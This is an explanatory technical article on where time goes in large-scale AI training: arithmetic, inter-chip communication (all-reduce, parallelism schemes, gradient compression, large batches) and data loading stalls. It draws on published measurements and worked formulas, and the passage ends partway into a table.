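# What takes the time in AI training as systems grow: computation, communication and input/output

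## What takes the time in a training step

Training an AI model means adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Llama 3 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. In each training step, the model processes a batch of data. Software calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the prediction error, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, on thousands of chips at once.

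Part of the time goes to computation, which is the arithmetic. Part goes to communication, because each chip sees only some of the data or holds only some of the model, so the chips have to send each other numbers. The rest goes to input/output, which is reading the training data and saving the model. Which of these limits the speed of training depends on the kind of model, how fast the chips are relative to the network between them, and how much data can move during the arithmetic, so the percentage of time spent on each is of little use without those details.

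### One step in order

A training step begins with ordinary processors fetching a batch of data from storage and preparing it. They decode and crop images, or cut text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works on. If the batch arrives late, the AI chips have to wait, which engineers call a data stall. Text requires much less data per second than images. In *MLSYS·IM*, a collection of formulas for estimating how much time and money machine-learning systems need, Janapa Reddi (2026) puts the rate for text below 1 MB per second for one server, compared with about 2 GB per second for a server training an image classifier on eight chips.

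The forward pass then runs the tokens through the model's layers in order, and each layer multiplies them by its weight matrices. Every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N floating-point operations (FLOP) per token.

The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse and produces the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the error. It takes twice as much computation as the forward pass because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass becomes two of the same size (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024, *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*). One computes the gradient of the weights, and the other computes the gradient of the layer's inputs, which the preceding layer needs to compute its own gradients. The backward pass therefore adds 4N FLOP per token, bringing the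 total to 6N. This count leaves out the comparison of tokens with one another (attention) and some smaller operations, which is a fair simplification until the texts get very long.

If many chips have processed different data, each now has a gradient for its own data only. The chips combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an exchange that leaves every chip with the sum. The optimizer then uses the gradient to compute new weights. This takes a few operations per weight however many tokens the batch contained, so with large batches it takes very little of the step's time. The chips also periodically write a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and optimizer state from which an interrupted run can resume. If they pause while they write, the fraction of time lost is the length of the pause divided by the interval between checkpoints.

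A full training step for Llama 3 405B took about six seconds, based on figures in Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each step processed a batch of 16.8 million tokens on 16,384 chips, which each averaged 400 trillion operations per second (400 TFLOP/s).

### The chip, its memory and the two networks

Those chips were NVIDIA H100s, which can in principle do 989 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the arithmetic the model needs per second as a share of the chips' stated peak. Llama 3's 400 TFLOP/s is therefore an MFU of about 41%, within the 30–45% that Janapa Reddi gives as normal for large training runs. Communication accounts for only part of the other 59%, because chips also lose time to reading and writing their own memory and to operations too small to fill the arithmetic units. Some runs also save memory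 by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass, and MFU doesn't include the second calculation.

The weights and intermediate results sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the chip. An H100 has 80 GB of it, according to NVIDIA. Eight H100s share a server and exchange data over a fast scale-up network, while a slower scale-out network connects the servers. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of an online textbook on scaling, gives the speeds of both networks. Dividing the chip's peak speed by the bandwidth of the memory or of either network gives a compute-to-bandwidth ratio, the number of operations the chip could do in the time one byte takes to arrive.

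| Where the byte comes from | Bandwidth per chip | FLOP per byte at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory (HBM) | 3,350 GB/s | about 300 |
| Another chip in the server (scale-up) | 450 GB/s each way | about 2,200 |
| A chip in another server (scale-out) | 50 GB/s each way | about 20,000 |

NVIDIA's specification lists higher figures of 1,979 TFLOP/s for arithmetic and 900 GB/s for the network. The first applies to matrices in which half the entries are zero, and the second is the total for both directions.

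Communication time depends on latency as well as bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however small the message is, and in Meta's cluster it could reach tens of microseconds. A large exchange consists of many messages that must be sent one after another, so the delays add up.

### Ways to divide the work

In data parallelism, each chip holds the whole model and processes its own part of the batch, and the chips combine their gradients in one all-reduce per step. Memory limits how large the model can be. With the usual optimizer, weights, gradients and optimizer state take about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with 5 billion parameters fills an 80 GB chip and leaves no room for intermediate results.

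Sharded data parallelism (called FSDP or ZeRO in software) avoids that by dividing the weights and optimizer state among the chips. Each chip gathers a layer's weights from the others just before it needs them and discards them afterwards. In its fullest form, this moves about 50% more data than plain data parallelism, according to Tazi and colleagues in *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a manual based on more than 4,000 training experiments.

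Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across several chips, which share every multiplication. The chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer before the next operation can start, so engineers mostly keep tensor parallelism inside a server. Tazi and colleagues measured a clear drop in speed when they moved from 8 chips, which fit in one server, to 16, which do not.

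Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a group of consecutive layers. Each chip sends only intermediate results to the next, which is very little data. But the chips with later layers are idle until the first tokens reach them, and those with earlier layers are idle at the end of a pass.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different chips hold different experts, and tokens reach them through an all-to-all exchange, in which every chip sends different data to every other chip.

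Large runs combine several forms of parallelism. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out that these forms correspond to the dimensions of the problem: the batch, the width of the layers, the number of layers, and the number of experts.

### Why the parts do not add up

A chip can send and receive data while its arithmetic units are busy. In data parallelism, the backward pass finishes the last layer's gradients first, so the chips can start summing them while they compute the gradients for earlier layers. Software usually collects gradients into blocks of about 25 MB before sending them, because many small messages would waste time on latency.

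Communication of this kind overlaps with computation. What remains, the time in which arithmetic units wait for data from other chips, is exposed communication, and only that lengthens the step. Leaving input/output aside,

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{arithmetic}} + T_{\text{exposed}} \;\geq\; \max\left(T_{\text{arithmetic}},\, T_{\text{communication}}\right)$$

If computation and communication overlap perfectly, the step takes as long as the slower of the two. Similarly, reading a batch of data adds no time if the batch arrives while the chips are still busy with the previous one. Some communication is hard to overlap, though. In tensor parallelism, the next operation needs the result of the exchange, so the chip may have nothing else to do while it waits.

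Published figures for "the share of communication" do not all measure the same thing, because communication can overlap with arithmetic. Suppose a step contains 10 seconds of arithmetic and 6 seconds of communication, of which 5 overlap. The step lasts 11 seconds. Communication runs for 55% of that time, but only 1 second, or 9%, is exposed. Both figures are correct, but a faster network could save only the exposed 9%. Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, as more studies should.

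An activity's share of the cost is different from its share of the time. Switches and cables cost the same even when communication overlaps entirely with computation and adds no time, and a waiting chip costs nearly as much as a working one. When Fernandez and colleagues went from 128 to 2,048 H100s, the chips spent far more of their time waiting, but the power each one drew fell only from 658 to 620 watts.

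### How many tokens it takes to hide the exchange

For pure data parallelism, one short formula gives the balance between arithmetic and communication. Suppose a model has N parameters, and each chip processes B tokens per step, achieves F FLOP/s, and has W bytes per second of network bandwidth. Each token requires 6N FLOP, so the arithmetic takes 6NB/F seconds per step.

K chips can exchange gradients by forming a ring, with each chip's gradient cut into K pieces. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the result on. After K−1 rounds, every chip holds one piece of the finished sum. Another K−1 rounds carry the finished pieces to every chip. Each chip has then sent 2(K−1)/K times the size of the gradient, which is nearly twice its size when K is large.

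Routing the data differently would not reduce the traffic as long as the chips do the adding. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that when a single number is summed across K chips, at least K−1 messages must pass before any chip can have the total, and each of the other K−1 chips must then receive at least one more. Switches that add numbers in transit can in theory halve the traffic, but *How to Think About GPUs* puts the gain in practice at about 30%.

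A gradient of N numbers at 2 bytes each occupies 2N bytes. The all-reduce therefore moves about 4N bytes per chip and takes 4N/W seconds, so that

$$\frac{T_{\text{communication}}}{T_{\text{arithmetic}}} = \frac{4N/W}{6NB/F} = \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{F}{WB}$$

N cancels because the gradients to send and the arithmetic that can overlap with sending them both grow in proportion to the size of the model. The ratio of communication time to computation time therefore depends on how fast the chip is relative to the network and how many tokens each chip processes.

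With F = 400 TFLOP/s and W = 50 GB/s, the rate of a single scale-out link, F/W is 8,000 and the two times are equal when B is about 5,300. A chip with fewer tokens than that per step cannot fully overlap the exchange with arithmetic. Llama 3's batch of 16.8 million tokens, spread over 16,384 chips, leaves each with about 1,000, so the exchange takes about five times as long as the arithmetic. For a model of 4 billion parameters, which would just about fit on one chip, the arithmetic takes 0.06 seconds and the exchange takes 0.32 seconds.

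Meta's run was much faster than that, partly because Meta divided the model itself among chips, which greatly lowers the ratio. But the factor of five is also too high for pure data parallelism on this hardware, because it assumes that each chip communicates only through its own 50 GB/s link. The eight chips in a server can first sum their gradients over the scale-up network and then send the result over all eight links together. *How to Think About GPUs* therefore uses 400 GB/s for W, which lowers the factor from about 5 to 0.65.

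Another correction goes in the opposite direction, because the forward pass produces no gradients and so cannot overlap with their exchange. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, counts only the backward pass as time available for overlap, which removes the 2/3 from the formula. The GPU chapter does the same, and also sets F to the chip's peak.

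| Assumptions | Tokens per chip needed to hide the exchange | Exchange ÷ arithmetic available as cover, at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB/s, 400 TFLOP/s, whole step as cover | 5,300 | 5.2 |
| 50 GB/s, 400 TFLOP/s, backward pass only | 8,000 | 7.8 |
| 400 GB/s, 400 TFLOP/s, whole step as cover | 670 | 0.65 |
| 400 GB/s, 400 TFLOP/s, backward pass only | 1,000 | 0.98 |
| 400 GB/s, 990 TFLOP/s (peak), backward pass only | 2,475 | 2.4 |

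A well-built cluster of H100s probably falls between the last two rows. The 400 TFLOP/s figure is an average over the whole step, including time spent waiting, so the arithmetic units must run faster than that while computing, though below peak. If so, 1,000 tokens per chip is at or below the practical minimum for pure data parallelism.

All of this leaves out latency. Janapa Reddi's formula for the all-reduce has a second term, 2(K−1)α, where α is the delay per hop. In a single ring of 16,384 chips with a delay of 10 microseconds per hop, that term comes to about a third of a second. A smaller model does not reduce it. Communication software can avoid much of this delay by summing along a branching tree instead of a ring, but the standard NVIDIA library that Fernandez and colleagues tested offered only rings for the gathering operations of sharded data parallelism.

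### Adding more chips

A rule named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl describes how far extra processors can speed up a fixed job. If a fraction p of the original running time can spread evenly over K processors and the rest cannot, the speed-up is

$$S(K) = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/K}$$

With p = 99%, 16,384 processors give a speed-up of 99, and no number of processors gives more than 100.

Strong scaling, which spreads a fixed batch over more chips, runs into this kind of limit. With K chips, each chip gets fewer tokens, so the arithmetic time falls as 1/K, while the all-reduce still takes 4N/W. With perfect overlap across the whole step, a step with a batch of 16.8 million tokens stops getting faster at about 3,100 chips if the bandwidth W is 50 GB/s, and at about 25,000 if W is 400 GB/s. Latency grows with the number of chips, which lowers these limits.

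The efficiency lost when chips are added depends heavily on how much work each chip has left. When Meta doubled its chips from 8,192 to 16,384 at a constant batch size, MFU fell from 43% to 41% and throughput rose by a factor of about 1.86. Fernandez and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a batch of only 32 texts of 4,096 tokens. When they went from 16 chips to 256, MFU fell from 40% to under 15%, so training ran less than six times faster on sixteen times the hardware. That batch is very small for a real training run, and at 256 chips it left about 500 tokens per chip.

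In weak scaling, the batch grows along with the number of chips. Each chip keeps the same B, so by the formula above the ratio of communication to arithmetic should stay the same. Fernandez and colleagues also tested this, using the same model, sharded data parallelism and 8,192 tokens per chip, which is several times the number required in even the strictest 400 GB/s row of the table. Up to 128 chips, the arithmetic hid nearly all the communication. Beyond that it no longer could, and at 2,048 chips each chip processed 37% fewer tokens per second than at 128. The volume of data per chip had barely changed, but the rings had grown longer, so the gathering operations took longer. The simple ratio is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much communication slows training.

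Weak scaling also changes the training itself, since each update averages over a larger batch of data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* describes the critical batch size as the point beyond which more data parallelism brings diminishing returns.

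## Exchanging gradients over slow networks, 2012–2019

In the 2010s, training on several machines usually meant data parallelism over ordinary Ethernet, at 1 to 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Even 10 Gbit/s is only 1.25 GB/s, a fortieth of the scale-out bandwidth of an H100. ResNet-50, an image classifier used as a standard test, has 25 million weights, so its gradient is 100 MB at 4 bytes per number. In an all-reduce, each chip sends nearly twice that, which takes about 0.16 seconds at 10 Gbit/s and 1.6 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. The exchange could overlap with the backward pass, but that took only 0.12 seconds on a P100, an NVIDIA chip from 2016, according to *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017).

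The number of weights cancels out of the ratio of communication to arithmetic for language models, but not for image models. A convolutional layer does a lot of arithmetic per weight because it applies the same few weights at every position in the image. ResNet-50 consists almost entirely of such layers. AlexNet, the classifier that made neural networks popular in 2012, has 62 million weights, mostly in layers that use each weight once per image. It has more data to send than ResNet-50 and less arithmetic to overlap with the sending. Recommendation models can have an even higher ratio of communication to arithmetic, because they hold huge tables of weights and use only a few rows for each example.

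### Parameter servers and the ring

Early systems exchanged gradients through parameter servers, machines that hold the weights. Every worker sent its gradient to the servers, which added up the gradients, updated the weights and sent the new weights back. Dean and colleagues trained networks at Google this way in 2012.

The server's network link is the bottleneck because it has to carry every worker's gradient. *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the communication time for p machines as 2(p−1) times the size of the gradient, divided by the bandwidth. For ResNet-50 on 64 machines at 10 Gbit/s, this is 9.8 seconds per step, compared with 0.15 seconds for a ring. Engineers can reduce the load on that link by spreading the weights over many servers. According to *Scaling Distributed Machine Learning with In-Network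 Aggregation* (Sapio, Canini and colleagues, 2019), with as many servers as workers, each worker sends its gradient once and receives the result once, which is about half the traffic of a ring, but this doubles the number of machines and the network bandwidth needed. If the servers run on the workers' machines instead, both jobs share the same links and the advantage over the ring disappears.

Workers also tend to finish at the same time, and sending all their gradients at once congests the network. *Boosting Distributed Machine Learning Training Through Loss-tolerant Transmission Protocol* (2023) describes how some transfers recover slowly from this congestion while the other workers wait. Some systems let workers continue without waiting, but their gradients are then based on outdated weights, so training needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

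The ring all-reduce works without the server. It was well known in supercomputing, but few people used it for neural networks until the Chinese company Baidu released a version in 2017. Baidu's researchers trained 31 times faster on 40 chips than on one, according to insideHPC's *Baidu Releases Fast Allreduce Library for Deep Learning* (2017). Uber's engineers based their own package, *Horovod* (2018), on Baidu's code, which they later replaced with NVIDIA's communication library.

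The table shows a ring of four chips, with each chip's gradient split into four pieces, a, b, c and d. In round 1, chip 1 sends its piece a to chip 2, chip 2 sends b to chip 3, chip 3 sends c to chip 4, and chip 4 sends d to chip 1.

| After round | Chip 1 has | Chip 2 has | Chip 3 has | Chip 4 has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d from chips 4, 1 | a from chips 1, 2 | b from chips 2, 3 | c from chips 3, 4 |
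| 2 | c from chips 3, 4, 1 | d from chips 4, 1, 2 | a from chips 1, 2, 3 | b from chips 2, 3, 4 |
| 3 | finished b | finished c | finished d | finished a |
| 4 | finished b, a | finished c, b | finished d, c | finished a, d |
| 5 | finished b, a, d | finished c, b, a | finished d, c, b | finished a, d, c |
| 6 | everything | everything | everything | everything |

If the gradient is 100 MB, each of the four chips sends six pieces of 25 MB, or 150 MB in total, and all four links are equally busy. If one chip acted as a parameter server instead, its link would have to carry 300 MB in and 300 MB out.

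To reduce latency, Goyal and colleagues preferred a scheme in which each server swaps half of the gradient with one partner, then a quarter with another, and so on. It moves the same volume of data as the ring, but 32 servers need 10 rounds instead of 62. In their tests it ran three times as fast.

### How long the exchange took

Sapio and colleagues profiled eight models on eight workers with P100 GPUs. They measured the arithmetic time on real hardware, but calculated how long the exchanges would take on a network running at its full 10 or 100 Gbit/s. They also report how much of the communication overlapped with arithmetic, so the exposed share can be calculated.

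| Model | Gradient | Communicating, 10 Gbit/s | Exposed, 10 Gbit/s | Communicating, 100 Gbit/s | Exposed, 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLight (advertising clicks) | 2,319 MB | 97% | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| LSTM (text) | 1,627 MB | 94% | 85% | 46% | 20% |
| BERT (text) | 1,274 MB | 67% | 65% | 17% | 11% |
| VGG19 (images) | 548 MB | 73% | 24% | 10% | under 1% |
| UGATIT (image generation) | 511 MB | 28% | 4% | 4% | under 1% |
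| NCF (recommendation) | 121 MB | 72% | 69% | 23% | 17% |
| SSD (object detection) | 98 MB | 26% | under 1% | 3% | under 1% |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 87 MB | 29% | 10% | 3% | under 1% |

At 10 Gbit/s, all but three of the models spent more than half their time communicating. VGG19 and NCF have nearly the same share, 73% and 72%, but two thirds of VGG19's communication overlapped with arithmetic and almost none of NCF's did. A faster network therefore helps NCF far more. (UGATIT's 4% is probably wrong. Its steps became 25% shorter at 100 Gbit/s, which would be impossible if so little were exposed.)

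These figures understate the communication time. DeepLight's exchange took about 2.0 seconds at 10 Gbit/s, which is barely enough to send its 2.3 GB gradient once, but in a ring of eight workers, each worker has to send 1.75 times the gradient's size.

Finely tuned systems on much better networks had the same problem. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (Coleman, Kang and colleagues, 2018) studied entries to two speed contests, many from engineers at companies such as Google, Intel and NVIDIA. DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers ran until April 2018, rewarded the shortest time to train an image classifier to a set accuracy. MLPerf followed later that year and added object detection and translation. The table gives the share of time that MLPerf entries spent communicating on V100s, the successor to the P100. Each server held eight chips, and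 the large systems had links of up to 100 Gbit/s.

| Model | One server | Many servers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 13% | 65% (80 servers) |
| SSD (object detection) | 15% | 42% (8 servers) |
| Mask R-CNN (object detection) | 26% | 48% (8 servers) |
| GNMT (translation) | 16% | 71% (32 servers) |
| Transformer (translation) | 16% | 35% (24 servers) |

On Amazon's cloud, with 25 Gbit/s between servers, communication's share of the time reached 77% for Mask R-CNN. Coleman and colleagues do not separate communication that held up computation from communication that ran alongside it, so a faster network might have saved much less time than their percentages suggest.

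The slower links between servers explain only part of the jump. NVIDIA's ResNet-50 entry for one server processed about 4,000 images per step, while its entry for 80 servers processed about 16,000. Each chip's share fell from about 500 images to 26, which left little computation to overlap with the gradient exchange.

### Sending less

Many researchers concluded that chips had to send less gradient data. In 2014, Seide and colleagues at Microsoft introduced 1-bit SGD, in which each chip sends only the sign of each number in its gradient, plus a common scale. The chip adds the rounding error to its next gradient, so later updates make up for it. According to *Deep Gradient Compression* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2017), 1-bit SGD sped up the training of speech models tenfold.

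Nobody had proved that 1-bit SGD always converges. Alistarh, Grubic and colleagues (2016), in *QSGD*, proposed a method with such a guarantee, based on random rounding. With s levels, it replaces each component of the gradient v by

$$Q_s(v_i) = \lVert v \rVert \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(v_i) \cdot \xi_i$$

where ξᵢ is |vᵢ|/‖v‖ rounded at random to the multiple of 1/s just above or below it. The odds are such that the average is exactly right. With four levels, 0.30 becomes 0.25 with a probability of 80% and 0.50 with a probability of 20%. The rounding adds noise, which can make training take more steps. Alistarh and colleagues proved that about 2.8 bits per number, instead of 32, are enough to keep the increase to a factor of two at most.

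Training with 4-bit or 8-bit gradients came within 0.3 percentage points of full-precision accuracy in the same number of passes over the data. At full precision, communication took more than 80% of the time when training AlexNet on 16 K80s, an older NVIDIA chip. With 4-bit gradients, communication took a quarter as long, and training ran 2.5 times as fast. Training ResNet-50 on eight chips sped up by only 26%. All the chips were in a single Amazon server that could not use NVIDIA's communication library, so slow software may account for part of the 80%.

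Lin and colleagues went much further and sent only the largest 0.1% of the numbers in each gradient. Each chip added up the rest locally until they were large enough to send, which took 600 to 1,000 steps for most weights. A naive version of this method lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point on a small image dataset. Lin and colleagues avoided the loss mainly by correcting how the optimizer carries momentum from step to step, and by gradually raising the share of withheld numbers at the start of training. Their method shrank ResNet-50's gradient from 97 MB to 0.35 MB, a factor of 277, and the model reached 76.2% accuracy, compared with 76.0% without compression.

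Lin and colleagues measured accuracy but only modelled the speed. They estimated that, with compression and links of only 1 Gbit/s, 64 four-chip machines would train AlexNet more than 40 times as fast as one machine. Without compression, the speedup would be about 30 times, even with 10 Gbit/s links. They assumed that selecting the largest numbers would take negligible time.

SwitchML, a system by Sapio and colleagues, sends the whole gradient and has the network switch add the workers' gradients together. Workers stream their gradients in small packets, and the switch sends back only the sums. Switches can add only integers and have little memory, so the workers first convert their numbers to scaled integers and send no more packets at a time than the switch has room for. Compared with an ideal ring on the same eight models, the calculated gain at 10 Gbit/s ranged from 1% for SSD to 80%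 for DeepLight. The prototype used a single switch, which limited it to one rack.

Chips can also synchronize only once in many steps, an idea that became important for training across distant data centres.

### Larger batches

Goyal and colleagues reduced the number of gradient exchanges instead of their size. Training ResNet-50 on eight P100s with 256 images per step took them 29 hours. With 256 chips and 8,192 images per step, it took one hour. Each chip still processed 32 images per step, but one pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million photos took 156 exchanges instead of 5,000.

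A larger batch means fewer updates, so each update has to be larger. Goyal and colleagues therefore multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of an update, by the same factor as the batch. If the weights barely change over k small steps, the k gradients are about the same as if the chips had calculated them all at the start, so one step k times as large ends up in nearly the same place. Early in training the weights change too quickly for this, so the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data. The error rate was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for small batches and 24.8% without the gradual start. The method stopped working well somewhere above 8,192 images per batch, and at about 16,000 the error rose to 24.8% even with the gradual start.

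Goyal and colleagues kept about 90% of the ideal speed-up when they went from 8 chips to 256, largely because of their network. They estimated that exchanging gradients during the backward pass, without slowing training, required about 15 Gbit/s per server, and their servers had 50 Gbit/s. Coleman and colleagues think the contest entries scaled worse because their chips were faster and, on Amazon's cloud, their links were slower.

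Others soon pushed the batch further. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, trained ResNet-50 in 15 minutes on 1,024 chips, with about 32,000 images per step and an accuracy of 74.9%. *Highly Scalable Deep Learning Training System with Mixed-Precision* (2018) doubled the batch again and brought ImageNet training down to four minutes. (Image training of this kind is also prone to data stalls, which communication figures leave out.)

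Very large batches increase processing speed more than they shorten training. In Coleman and colleagues' data, ResNet-50 on 80 servers processed images 28 times as fast as on one server but reached the target accuracy 22 times as fast, because it needed 82 passes over the data instead of 63. A translation model on 24 servers processed text 11 times as fast but finished training less than four times as fast.

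### When compression pays

By 2020, cloud customers could rent servers with 100 Gbit/s links, but training still scaled badly. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Network the Bottleneck of Distributed Training?*, trained three image models on 64 V100s in eight such servers. ResNet-50 reached 72% of the ideal speed-up and VGG16 reached 60%. The gradient exchange never used more than 32 of the 100 Gbit/s, and raising the bandwidth beyond 25 Gbit/s barely helped. The processors that handle network traffic were also mostly idle, and Zhang and colleagues attributed the poor scaling to the communication software.

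They then simulated the same training with a fully used network. At 100 Gbit/s, all three models came close to 100% of the ideal speed-up without any compression. At 10 Gbit/s, shrinking the gradient by a factor of 2 to 5 was enough for most of the gain, though VGG16 needed up to 10. No model needed the factors in the hundreds that compression researchers were reporting. The simulation is fairly credible because it matched the real measurements at 1 and 10 Gbit/s, where the real network was also fully used. But it covered only image classifiers, which are among the easiest models to scale according to Sapio and colleagues' figures.

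Agarwal and colleagues compared three gradient compression methods with PyTorch's standard data parallelism, which overlaps the gradient exchange with the backward pass. They ran ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and BERT on up to 96 V100 GPUs, with about 10 Gbit/s between servers. Compression was faster in six of more than 200 setups. The comparison favoured compression, because they counted only the time per step and ignored any loss of accuracy.

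Compressing gradients takes computation, so it competes with the backward pass for the same chip. In one set of tests, running the two at once was slower than running them one after the other, so using compression meant losing the benefit of overlap.

Many compressed gradients also cannot be combined with an all-reduce. In signSGD, which sends only the sign of each number, as one bit, and takes a majority vote, every chip has to receive every other chip's signs. The data each chip receives therefore grows with the number of chips, while in a ring all-reduce it stays almost constant. Even with 32-fold compression, signSGD moves more data than an uncompressed ring all-reduce on more than 64 chips. On 96 chips, a step of ResNet-101 took 1,042 milliseconds with signSGD and 262 without compression.

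PowerSGD, the best of the three methods, avoids this problem. It approximates each layer's gradient by the product of two thin matrices, which chips can sum in the usual way. We can work out when PowerSGD saves time from Agarwal and colleagues' figures for ResNet-50 on 64 chips. The gradient is 97 MB and the backward pass takes 122 milliseconds. PowerSGD makes the gradient 72 times smaller but takes 45 milliseconds to compress and decompress it.

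In a ring of 64, each chip sends 191 MB, which takes 153 milliseconds at 10 Gbit/s. PowerSGD cuts that to 2 milliseconds, but the compression itself takes 45 milliseconds. Without compression, software can send the gradient in blocks of 25 MB, so that the first three blocks travel during the backward pass, which slows down by about 7%. Only the last 22 MB remain to be sent after the pass ends, and they take 35 milliseconds, which is less than the time PowerSGD spends on compression.

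| Network | Uncompressed, without overlap | Uncompressed, with overlap | PowerSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 1,650 ms | 1,528 ms | 188 ms |
| 10 Gbit/s | 275 ms | 165 ms | 169 ms |
| 100 Gbit/s | 137 ms | 134 ms | 167 ms |

The times cover the backward pass and the gradient exchange and ignore latency. At 1 Gbit/s, PowerSGD is eight times as fast. At 10 Gbit/s, it would be much faster than software that did not overlap the exchange with the backward pass, but it roughly matches software that does. At 100 Gbit/s, it makes this part of the step 25% slower. In Agarwal and colleagues' own model, the break-even point is also near 9 Gbit/s for ResNet-50 and about 15 Gbit/s for BERT, which has a much larger gradient.

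Batch size also affects whether compressing gradients saves time. On 96 chips, PowerSGD sped up ResNet-101 training by 42.5% with 16 images per chip but slowed it by 6.3% with 64.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that compressing gradients by a factor of about 4 would be enough for nearly perfect scaling at 10 Gbit/s. Sending gradients as 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers already compresses them by a factor of 2, with almost no drawback. *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios* (2024) criticizes earlier studies for comparing their methods with 32-bit training, and argues that compression is useful only if training with it reaches a given accuracy sooner than 16-bit training does.

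The case against compression weakens as chips get faster relative to the network. Agarwal and colleagues' model predicts that with chips 3.5 times as fast on the same 10 Gbit/s network, PowerSGD would speed up ResNet-50 training by a factor of 1.75. The faster chips would shorten both the arithmetic and the compression, but not the exchange of uncompressed gradients. Sapio and colleagues estimated that four of their eight models would saturate even a 100 Gbit/s network with chips less than four times as fast as the P100.

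## Loading data and saving the model, 2018–2026

Image training in the 2010s also lost time to data stalls, in which the AI chips wait for their next batch. Ordinary processors decode each photo, then crop and flip it at random to make the model more accurate. To avoid a stall, the processors have to prepare each batch while the chips work on the previous one, so faster chips leave them less time.

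*Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training* (Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons a batch can be late, fetch stalls and prep (preparation) stalls. In a fetch stall, the AI chips wait for storage to deliver data. In a prep stall, the data have arrived but the processors have not finished decoding and altering them. Training runs at the rate of the slowest step, whether that is storage delivering images, the processors preparing them or the AI chips training on them.

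Timers in the training program cannot measure these stalls reliably. When data reach one chip late, the other chips wait for its gradient, and their timers count the wait as training. Mohan and colleagues therefore ran each job three times. The first run measured G using artificial data already on the chips. The second used real data held entirely in memory, so any slowdown came from preparation. The third started with none of the data in memory and could keep only a limited amount there, so any further slowdown came from storage.

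### Waiting for images

Mohan and colleagues tested servers at Microsoft with eight V100 GPUs, 24 processor cores, 500 GB of memory and a solid-state drive that could read 530 MB/s in random order. When memory could hold 35% of the training data, nine image and audio models spent 10–70% of their training time waiting for data from storage.

Some of that waiting was avoidable. An operating system keeps recently read files in memory and discards those that have gone unused the longest. Training reads every image once per pass, in a new random order, so the system often discards an image that training is about to need. With 35% of the data in memory, each pass should have read only the other 65% from the drive, but it read 85%. The drive delivers about 4,600 images per second if each is 115 KB, the average in ImageNet. Counting the images already in memory, training gets 7,100 per second if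 it reads 65% from the drive and 5,400 if it reads 85%. Chips that could train on 10,000 images per second would be idle 29% of the time at the higher rate and 46% at the lower. To reduce the extra reads, Mohan and colleagues filled the memory once and never discarded anything.

More memory does not speed up data preparation. ResNet-50 needed three or four processor cores per V100 to avoid stalls. Lighter models such as AlexNet and ResNet-18 needed 12 to 24, because the V100 processes their images faster. The servers had only three cores per AI chip, so ResNet-18 spent half its time waiting for prepared images, even though the software moved part of the preparation onto the AI chips. Three cores were enough for the 1080 Ti, a slower NVIDIA chip, so much of the V100's extra speed was wasted on ResNet-18.

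Adding machines makes fetch stalls worse if they all read from the same storage. Yang and Cong (2019), in *Accelerating Data Loading in Deep Neural Network Training*, describe this with a simple model. Suppose the storage system delivers R images per second in total and each machine can train on V images per second. Then p machines can train on pV images per second, which the storage can supply only if

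$$p \leq \frac{R}{V}$$

Once storage is delivering data as fast as it can, adding machines doesn't speed up training. Faster chips use data more quickly, so the same storage can supply fewer machines. On Lassen, a supercomputer with four V100 GPUs per machine, training ResNet-50 on up to 8 machines involved almost no waiting for data. The wait became significant at 16 machines and took up most of the training time at larger numbers.

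Together, the machines have enough memory for the whole dataset, but most of the images each machine needs for a random batch are in another machine's memory. Yang and Cong avoided most of this traffic by having each machine process the images in the batch that it already holds. This doesn't change the result, because the gradients from all the machines are summed at the end. Some machines hold more of the batch than others, so some images still have to move to even out the work, but with 128 images per chip this is only about 3.4% of the batch.

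In a test that only loaded images, this method loaded ImageNet 34 times as fast as the standard method on 256 machines. In training on 64 machines, the speedup was a factor of 1.9, because computation became the bottleneck once the data arrived on time.

### Why text needs so little data

Mohan and colleagues also tested BERT and a translation model, and neither stalled waiting for data. One reason is that software can split text into tokens once, before training, and reuse the result, whereas image models need new random crops in every pass. The larger reason is that language models do a lot of arithmetic for each byte they read.

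ResNet-50's forward pass takes about 8 billion operations per image, so a full training step takes about 24 billion per image. Training a language model with N parameters takes 6N operations per token, and a token is about 4 bytes of text. The last column below shows how much data one H100 reads. The first two figures in that column follow from measurements in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026), and the third follows from Llama 3's batch size and step time.

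| Model | Data | FLOP to train on it | FLOP per byte | Data read per chip |
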